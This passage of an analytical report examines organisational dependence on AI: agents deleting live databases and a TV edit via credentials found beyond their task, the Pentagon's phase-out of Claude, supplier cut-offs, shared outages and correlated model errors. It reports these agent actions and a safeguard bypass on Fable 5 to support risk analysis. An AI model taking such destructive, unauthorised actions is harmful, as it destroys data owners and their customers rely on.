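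The change made the same token much less dangerous without removing any of its permissions. On *Ajar*'s scale, deleting a database that other businesses use has a weight of 27 because it is irreversible and affects somebody else. The weight drops to 3 once the owner can undo the deletion. Scoping the token would have required someone to foresee which operations were dangerous and who might need them, whereas a delay protects against mistakes nobody foresaw, including those made by people.

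The main ways to limit a token would have worked differently at PocketOS.

| Limit | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| The token works only in staging | Prevents it, but the token could not manage the live service's web addresses |
| The token can change only web addresses | Prevents it |
| The token expires after an hour | Prevents it, unless the agent finds the token within that hour |
| Deletion takes 48 hours to become final | Allows it, but lets PocketOS undo it |

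*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes calculating an agent's permissions afresh for every task. Companies have traditionally given employees permissions by role, because nobody could adjust them for each piece of work. But an agent receives its task as text, so software can read the task and issue only the permissions it requires. The paper argues that this should keep working as agents become more capable, because even an agent that reasons better cannot misuse a credential that does not exist.

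The argument is sound for credentials that do not exist, but PocketOS's token was already there. Nobody had issued it to the agent, so controlling only what the agent was given would have made no difference. Companies that use task-based permissions therefore also need to remove old credentials from anywhere an agent can read. The software could also give an agent the wrong permissions for a task.

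In the days after the incident, Railway changed how deletion worked to make it more reversible, but it promised only to review how customers choose tokens. In a discussion on its customer forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user called the scope of its tokens "pretty dangerous". Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service, which uses short-lived tokens, lets customers choose the projects an agent can reach and gives the agent a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent that can't invent new operations can still use a permitted tool at the wrong moment.

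Soft deletion only helps if somebody notices the problem before the recovery window closes. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive at six on a Friday evening and staff returned at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours would have passed and the data would be gone. The window also gives no protection if the same token can be used to shorten it. And soft deletion can't recover a secret that an agent has sent to a stranger, or a payment that the recipient has already spent.

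Some companies outside Railway have fared worse. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), a Russian news report from July, describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Another agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, destroying months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. In both cases, a recent copy that the agent could not reach would have allowed the work to be restored after a delay.

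## What happens when an organisation must give up a model

The car rental firms discovered how much they relied on PocketOS when its database disappeared. An organisation may likewise learn how much it relies on an AI model only when it has to give the model up. In February 2026 the US government ordered the Defense Department to stop using Anthropic's Claude within six months, and the department took a little over seven. This is good evidence that Claude was hard to replace, but it doesn't show whether people checked its output. In August OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the programming tool Cursor, but it reversed the decision before Cursor had to manage without them.

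### The order to stop using Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

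On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave some, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the department had to replace the model during a war.

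Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, the defence technology company Palantir's platform for combining intelligence from many sensors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Claude as deeply integrated into it. According to a BBC report carried in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed them into Claude and other language models to identify potential targets, among other tasks. Maven also contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tools, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anyone replacing Claude would have had to check that these prompts and workflows still worked with another model.

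### Seven months of removal

Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The court's account records when these agencies ended access, but not when their work returned to normal.

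The Defense Department's deadline moved twice, as Breaking Defense (2026) found by comparing two nearly identical memos from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies.

| Instruction | Time allowed | Resulting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, early March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

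CBS News reported that the first memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and that only Davies could grant exceptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical activities. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the memo also told officials to remove Claude from critical systems first. The systems given priority for removal could therefore also have the strongest case for an exception.

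In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In June the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

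Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. They also described Claude as embedded in Maven.

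Both accounts could be true if Maven's main functions had moved while some users kept Claude. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some may have known only part of the system. Michael didn't say what the 90% was a share of. If he meant systems, the remaining tenth might have been the hardest to move, or nobody had hurried to move them.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*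 (2026) explains that the Washington judges didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the second law didn't require one.

The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

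Lin found it undisputed that once the department had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not access it, change it or shut it down. The department could therefore keep Claude running until a replacement was ready, so the case was a weaker test of dependence than a sudden loss would have been.

### Claims made while bargaining

Both sides had reasons to exaggerate or play down the department's reliance on Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from. He then threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant declaring Claude essential to national security. He was trying to win a concession, so neither the claim nor the threat is strong evidence of how hard Claude was to replace.

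The same caution applies to later statements. Trump said "we don't need it" to justify the ban. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon called Claude a "critical capability" while arguing that no vendor should be able to restrict such a tool. Anthropic testified that government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, but it was suing to keep those customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which may have been sincere but also made the company look reasonable.

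Admissions that weaken the speaker's own side deserve more weight. Stanley's estimate that the transition would take more than a month to begin was hard to reconcile with Trump's claim. Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", though this also supported his policy of buying several. His statement that users liked the newer version of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude deserves less weight, because he was defending a decision his department had already made and cited no test.

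The strongest evidence is that the department kept using a product from a company it had called a national security risk, during a war, for weeks after Hegseth's original deadline. Officials had an obvious political reason to stop sooner. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

### The cut-off Cursor avoided

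Cursor, the tool PocketOS was using when an agent deleted its database, lets developers choose among models from several companies. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply future ones. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service, because other companies run by Elon Musk had broken theirs. It gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest period their contract provided.

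Developers would still have been able to use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). But Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) pointed out that some features would not have worked this way, because they required models supplied through Cursor.

Cursor also had its own coding model, Composer 2, which it had built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor told two US congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Its substitute for one outside supplier therefore depended on another supplier, which it might also have to give up.

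The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date (Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how people may use its models and their output (The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). By then SpaceX had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. Neither report gives the number of developers who had changed models in the meantime.

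The case shows how little warning a customer may get. An organisation that needs longer than its contractual notice period to replace a model will have to work without one, unless the supplier grants an extension. The reversal doesn't show that Cursor depended on OpenAI, because OpenAI also stood to lose revenue from a popular product and the companies kept their financial terms secret.

### Replacement time and lost output

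*Replacement time* is the time from when an organisation learns that it must give up a system to when it can do the same work to the same standard without it. If the new models worked as well as Claude, the Defense Department's replacement time was at most about 220 days, from the order on 27 February to the announcement on 5 October. The department may have reached that standard earlier for most of its work.

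*Lost output* is the work that doesn't get done in the meantime. If an organisation can do a share *q* of its normal work without the system, and goes *T* days without a working replacement, then

lost output = (1 − *q*) × *T*

measured in days of normal work. The two measures can differ widely. The department took seven months, but it may have lost very little output because Claude kept running while officials installed the alternatives.

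Suppose two organisations each send a model 1,000 requests a day, and each can do only 60% of its normal work without a model. The first keeps its instructions in a form that any model can use and has 200 old cases for testing a new model, so it can switch in a day. The second has written hundreds of prompts around the quirks of one model and connected that model to a dozen internal systems, so it needs six months to switch.

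| | First organisation | Second organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replacement time | 1 day | 180 days |
| Lost output if the model disappears without warning | 0.4 days | 72 days |
| Lost output with 76 days' notice | None | 41.6 days |
| Lost output if the old model runs until the new one is ready | None | None |

If both organisations suddenly lost the model, the second would lose 180 times as much work as the first, though a report on how often each uses AI would rank them as equals. These figures are based on the second organisation's output staying at 60% until the switch is complete. If output recovered steadily instead, the organisation would lose about half as much work.

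Lost output is difficult to measure even when people report large differences. One US official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to features the government's platform lacked, such as tools for building agents or connecting the AI to an inbox. Government users who never had those features with Claude wouldn't lose them when Claude was withdrawn.

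The Defense Department replaced Claude with other language models, so its experience shows only how much it relied on one supplier. Even if it could switch between models in an afternoon, it might still have been unable to function without any of them. Buying from several companies, as Michael recommends, reduces dependence on a single supplier but not on language models in general.

### Other reasons for a slow removal

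A long replacement time could reflect contracts, security clearance or convenience, even if people checked everything the model produced.

Signing a new supplier doesn't seem to have been the main delay at the Defense Department. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks within hours of the ban, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Officials still had to notify existing contractors, and each contractor had to certify that it had complied.

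Clearance is a more plausible explanation. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance, and the department and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model before approving it for operations. If they applied similar checks to OpenAI's and xAI's models, the approvals alone could have taken months.

Convenience may have added to this. Hegseth's order allowed six months from the start, so people who liked Claude had little reason to give it up in the second month. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools "throughout the whole period of the controversy".

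The objection is therefore right about unchecked output, because replacement time measures only how hard a system is to replace. An analyst might verify every target Claude suggested and still need months to move to another model. Conversely, the staff of the first organisation in the example might accept every answer without reading it, whichever model they were using. Planting known errors, as researchers did with doctors, would show whether people check the output.

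Replacement time should still include the time spent on clearance, because if Claude had suddenly failed, the department would have had to wait for the approvals or use an untested model in a war. But an organisation should time each stage separately, because the remedies differ. Suppose approvals take 120 of the second organisation's 180 days and rebuilding its prompts takes the other 60. Approving a spare model in advance would cut its replacement time to 60 days, while rewriting the prompts in advance would cut it only to 120.

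An organisation can find these figures without waiting for a supplier dispute. It could move one workflow to a second model for a week, time each stage and count how much work the staff complete. Repeating the test with no model would show whether the staff rely on that supplier or on AI in general.

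## Many organisations relying on the same few models

If many organisations use the same few foundation models (large general-purpose models on which companies build many separate products), their backup plans can all fail together, even if each plan is sensible and each organisation relies on AI only modestly. An organisation can find out how long it would take to switch by testing a second model, but it still won't know how many others plan to switch to that model on the same day.

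Suppose 100 clinics in a region use the same model to sort patients' messages by urgency. A clinic that loses the model can hire temporary staff from a local agency, which has enough people to cover ten clinics. If two clinics lose the model, the agency can cover both and patients notice little. If all 100 lose it, 90 clinics have nobody to sort the messages. The model is therefore critical to the region's health care, even though each clinic had a workable plan and nobody gave the model any authority. A clinic would not discover this by examining only its own arrangements.

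Clinics that rely on the same model could also suffer a shared error, in which the model keeps working but gives all of them the same wrong answer. People notice an outage within minutes, but they may miss a shared error for months because a clinic that compares its results with its neighbours' will find that they match. Outages and shared errors are both correlated failures, the ordinary counterpart of Carlsmith's correlation case.

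### How correlation changes the risk

Suppose each of *n* organisations fails on a given day with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. If *r* is 0, knowing that one organisation has failed doesn't help predict whether another has, and if *r* is 1, they all fail on the same days.

The expected share of organisations that fail is *p*, whatever the correlation. To find how much the share varies, count each organisation as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each count has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has covariance *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The total contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, and turning the total into a share means dividing by *n*²:

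variance of the share failing = *p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*]

The standard deviation is the square root of this. For 100 organisations that each fail 2% of the time, it works out as follows.

| Correlation (*r*) | Average number failing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 14.0 |

Adding more organisations doesn't remove this risk. The standard deviation of the share shrinks towards zero as *n* grows if there is no correlation, but with a correlation of 0.5 it stays at about 9.9 percentage points even for a million organisations.

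The standard deviation doesn't determine how bad the worst days are, but a simple case illustrates them. Suppose that on half of all days the 100 organisations fail or survive together, with a 2% chance of failing, and that on the other half each has a 2% chance of failing independently. The correlation is then 0.5, and all 100 fail together on about one day in 100. If they always failed independently, ten or more would fail on the same day only about once in 29,000 days. An inspector looking at any one organisation would see the same 2% failure rate in both cases.

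Correlation between failures matters only if the harm grows faster than the number of failures. If each failure costs a clinic €10,000 and has no other effect, the 100 clinics lose an average of €20,000 a day, whether or not they fail together. But if the clinics rely on a staffing agency that can cover only ten of them, independent failures would almost never leave a clinic without help, while correlated failures would leave 90 without help on one day in 100.

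### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

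According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed its controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it also trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

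The suspension reached many people but probably did little damage. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who could use it. Few of them could have come to rely on it in three days. For this reason, the Japanese news report *「生成AIは大手なら安心」とは限らない* (石川, 2026) concluded that most companies had probably felt no immediate effect. NDTV quotes an executive's warning that such a loss can disrupt entire business processes, but gives no figures for how many businesses this suspension disrupted.

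Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports that Suvrankar Datta's team at Ashoka University had planned to test Fable 5 on medical questions and build its work around the model. The team went back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect. Most users could also switch to Opus 4.8, so they still had Claude after losing Anthropic's newest model.

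A similar order a year after a model's launch could do far more harm, because businesses would have had time to build on the model. They would have almost no warning, whereas the Defense Department had six months to replace Claude, and Cursor's contract with OpenAI gave it 76 days. The research firm Forrester, whose advice 石川 summarises, points out that the law might forbid a supplier to warn its customers. Forrester adds that moving to a supplier outside the United States only exchanges one government's control for another's. A single order could cover several suppliers in one country, so they share a weakness even if they have no equipment in common.

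### Three services down on one morning

On Thursday, 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half of one another. Such services often have outages, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

| Service | Main period of trouble (Pacific time) | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
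| Grok | From 6:30 a.m., for about three and a half hours | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |

Most of these times and causes come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and the start time of Claude's outage comes from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

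The Claude and Grok outages may have shared a cause. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Anthropic is one of its customers, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it pays $1.25 billion a month for one of SpaceX's data centres. But Anthropic had not said whether the Memphis outage affected Claude when Engadget published *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

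OpenAI's failure is harder to connect to the other outages. According to ITPro, some people suggested that users who had lost access to Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention extra traffic, so this remains a guess. The large cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime that day.

If Memphis explains the Claude and Grok outages, the ChatGPT outage could be a coincidence. Suppose each service were down 1% of the time, in outages of an hour each. If all the outages were independent, the three services would be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But if one event disabled Claude and Grok for three hours, there would be roughly a 4% chance that an unrelated ChatGPT outage overlapped with it. The true chance may be higher, because companies tend to change their systems, and people tend to use them,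 during working hours.

ChatGPT users sent more than 340,000 reports to the outage-tracking site Downdetector, its most for ChatGPT in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. That number counts complaints and doesn't measure how many people lost access or how the outage affected them. Cursor also had trouble, which it blamed on problems at Grok and Claude. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) recorded disruptions to both the OpenAI and the Claude services that Duke University offers. A student or employee who had one as a backup for the other might have been unable to use either.

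Google's Gemini was the best substitute among the large services because it had only limited problems. Switching to an older Claude model, as Datta's team had done in June, might not have worked, since International Business Times lists Opus 4.8 among the models with raised error rates. An older model from the same supplier protects a customer if the newest one is withdrawn, but perhaps not if the supplier's equipment fails.

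Two earlier outages at OpenAI have better-documented causes. On 23 July, failed network maintenance at one of its infrastructure providers disrupted traffic into and out of a whole region, according to OpenAI (2026). After service recovered, the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks caused a second disruption. On 25 July, a faulty update by OpenAI itself broke an internal service that handles logins and other functions for ChatGPT, Codex and the connection that outside software uses, so all three had errors at the same time (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers reversed the update, but 94 minutes later an automatic process installed it again.

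### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It used published results from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions in many subjects.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
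|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and her colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same answer if they came from the same company, were of similar size or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for those shared features. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X chose the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

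Some of this agreement has innocent explanations. One wrong answer may be more plausible than the others, so people would tend to choose it too. If the answer key contains mistakes, every model that gives the right answer will appear to make the same error, which would affect the most accurate models most. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, whether nearly right or absurd.

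The 60% figure is not the correlation *r* in the formula above. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas *r* depends on how often they are wrong together in the first place. The chance that two models with the same error rate *p* both give the same wrong answer is

[*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)] × *a*

where *a* is the share of joint errors on which they agree. With *p* at 10%, *r* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.6, the two give the same wrong answer to 3.3% of all questions. If the errors were independent and each wrong answer were a random choice among three, the figure would be 0.33%.

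The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and people rated 450 of the pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. This is closer to *r*, but part of it may come from errors in the human ratings. If a person rated a good CV too low, all the models would seem to have made the same mistake.

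Other experiments from 2025 found similar patterns. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. The newest models in Kim's CV experiment date from 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models. If more accurate models still make more similar mistakes, today's models may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

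### When a shared model makes everyone worse off

The theory behind this work comes from a 2021 model by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In the model, firms hiring from the same pool of applicants can use either their own evaluators or a common algorithm. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's evaluators, the firms can make worse hires overall when they all use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan call the widespread use of one algorithm "monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

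An invented example with two firms shows how this can happen. Each firm will hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 4 and 2 to either firm, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. The only mistake evaluators can make is ranking the best candidate last. Each firm's own recruiters make this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's. The software makes it only 8% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

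| Your firm uses | Value to you if the other firm uses its recruiters | Value to you if the other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiters | 6.84 | 6.58 |
| The software | 7.30 | 6.68 |

Each firm gains from the software whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.68, less than the 6.84 it would get if neither had adopted it, but neither can do better by going back to its recruiters while the other keeps the software. With separate recruiters, the best candidate goes unhired only if both teams misjudge her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With the shared software, she goes unhired 8% of the time.

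If the software misjudged the best candidate less than 4% of the time, the firms would be better off sharing it. A shared model is therefore harmless, or even useful, if it is accurate enough to make up for losing a second opinion. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, although those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

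Some applicants also benefit when all firms use the same model, because those whom the firms agree on receive several offers and can choose the job they like best. Peng and Garg predicted this in earlier theoretical work, and the simulation found the same effect. Using the same model also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications. Applicants who applied to 30 firms instead of one were about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

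An applicant whom the model underrates may be rejected everywhere for the same reason, which these averages don't show. The simulation also fixed the number of jobs, so one person's wrong rejection gave somebody else a job. But if 100 hospitals share a model that overlooks a rare disease, no other patient gains from the missed diagnoses.

### What financial authorities measure

This problem particularly concerns financial regulators, because banks that act on the same wrong forecast might all sell the same assets at once. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, listed reliance on a few AI suppliers and more closely correlated markets among the dangers of AI. In October 2025 it published indicators that authorities could use to monitor this reliance, but found that most authorities had only begun monitoring it. They lacked common definitions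 of AI uses and comparable data across countries, and they struggled to judge how critical each use was.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, found in a 2024 survey of firms that a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers. The three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers, and the top three cloud companies accounted for 73% of mentions of cloud suppliers. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey counts how often firms named each supplier, so a minor chatbot has the same weight as a system that approves loans.

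The EU requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. Its supervisory authorities used these registers to draw up their first list of critical technology providers, published in November 2025. They considered how many firms relied on each company for important functions and how easily those firms could replace it. The list has 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A bank may use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, in which case the list covers the seller but may not reveal the model.

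Counting contracts can make a market look more diverse than it is. Suppose five software companies each supply a fifth of a country's banks. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares, which gives 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 on a scale where 1 means a monopoly. If four of the five build their products on the same AI model and the fifth uses a different one, the measure for the models is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Forrester advises companies to ask their software suppliers for a list of the AI models in each product, and regulators could require the same.

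To calculate the variance in the formula above, the authorities would need to know how often firms' systems fail together, or produce the same error from the same input, which they could not learn from even a complete list of models. They could test for shared errors by sending identical practice cases to many banks and comparing the answers. They would also need to know how long each bank would take to replace its system.

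### Whether a second vendor helps

A second vendor protects an organisation against an outage if it doesn't rely on the same data centre or network as the first, isn't subject to the same government orders, and has room for new customers. If three vendors of equal size serve the whole market and one fails, each of the others must carry 50% more traffic. They can do so only if they normally use no more than two-thirds of their capacity. With *k* equal vendors, the limit is (*k* − 1)/*k*, or 90% for ten. A vendor can reserve capacity for certain customers, but this leaves less for everyone else.

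Having several vendors does less to prevent shared errors. In the earlier example of 100 organisations that each fail 2% of the time, suppose that failures among those using the same vendor's model have a correlation of 0.5. The organisations could all use one vendor or split equally among four.

| Arrangement | Average correlation between two organisations | Standard deviation of the number failing |
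|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0.50 | 9.9 |
| Four vendors, no correlation between vendors | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| Four vendors, correlation of 0.3 between vendors | 0.35 | 8.3 |

With unrelated vendors, the standard deviation falls by about half. With a correlation of 0.3 between vendors, it falls by only about a sixth. (All these correlations are invented, since nobody has measured them for organisations.)

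Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with their CV ratings, simulating firms that use models to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms all used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20). Using different models therefore gave many more applicants an interview, but fewer than independent decisions would have. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuited to the work, so zero is not the right target.

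An organisation can also use a second vendor's model to check the first model's answers and pass any disagreement to a person. In the earlier example, in which each model is wrong 10% of the time, the check would miss only the 3.3% of cases where both give the same wrong answer. That is a third of the original errors, but ten times the 0.33% the organisation would expect if it assumed the models' errors were independent.

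The number of disagreements is a poor guide to how well such a check works. The two models would disagree in about 19% of cases if their errors were independent, but in only about 11% with the correlated errors. A manager who saw disagreements fall after an upgrade might conclude that the models had improved, when they might only have become more alike. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to grade others. The grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

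An organisation considering a second vendor could test both models on a few hundred old cases with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. If the models share most of their errors, a human specialist who decides without seeing either answer may be a better check, even if she makes more mistakes than the second model. In the example, a specialist who was wrong 20% of the time, independently of the first model, would miss the first model's errors in at most 2% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the second model. But she would need time to judge each case herself.

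## How the three routes grow and feed one another

In most of the cases so far, one route is clearly stronger than the other two. The ratings below are judgements based on the published evidence, and a court ruling or a good experiment could change several of them.

| Case | Formal authority | De facto dependence | Operational access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | Strong on paper: a contract lets it renew prescriptions | Unknown: physicians review everything, but nobody has tested how carefully | Weak for now: a physician releases each renewal |
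| Diella in Albania | Weak: the decree lists no decisions | None known: no reported tender evaluation | Weak: links to state registers are still plans |
| SKAI in Kazakhstan | Disputed: the fund counts its vote, but the regulator objects | Unknown: it votes with the majority | Weak: it reads documents |
| SCHUFA's credit scores | Usually none: lenders decide | Strong: lenders refuse almost everyone with a low score | None: it supplies a number |
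| nH Predict | None: officially a guide | Strong if the alleged staff target existed | None reported |
| AI advice in trials with doctors | None: doctors could ignore it | Strong for accepted errors, unclear for lost skill | None: it displays advice |
| AI-written code at one company | Partial: some changes need only AI approval | Growing: people review 68% of changes, down from 89% | Moderate: agents edit code that reaches users |
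| The PocketOS agent | None: nobody asked it to delete anything | None: its task could have waited | Strong: it found a token that could delete the live database |
| Claude at the Defense Department | None reported | Strong: replacement took about seven months, though nobody knows how well staff checked it | Unknown: it ran inside classified systems |
| Shared foundation models | None | Modest for each user, strong for all of them together | Depends on the product |

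Formal authority has the least evidence of the three routes. Apart from the code approvals, no system in the table is known to make binding decisions that take effect before a person can stop them. Dependence is the hardest route to rate, because a contract or a list of permissions reveals little about whether people check what they approve.

### Three patterns of growth

Formal authority usually grows in dated, signed steps. Anyone can look up when Utah made its agreement with Doctronic and what must happen before the next phase. But a dated grant may give less authority than it seems to, as with SKAI's seat, which may be unlawful. Some grants also attract little notice. The software company that let AI approve certain code changes only had to change an internal policy.

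Dependence grows with volume, habit and lost skill. If the amount of code doubles but reviewers' hours don't, they can't read it as carefully as before. Habit can form quickly. Within a single session of Anthropic's experiment, the testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command. Skill is probably lost more slowly, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether it was lost at all.

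But dependence doesn't always build gradually. Doctors in the diagnostic trials accepted wrong advice within a session of little more than an hour. If UnitedHealth's managers did tell staff to stay within 1% of nH Predict's figures, that instruction created dependence whatever the staff's habits. An organisation can also reduce its dependence on one supplier, as the Defense Department's replacement of Claude shows.

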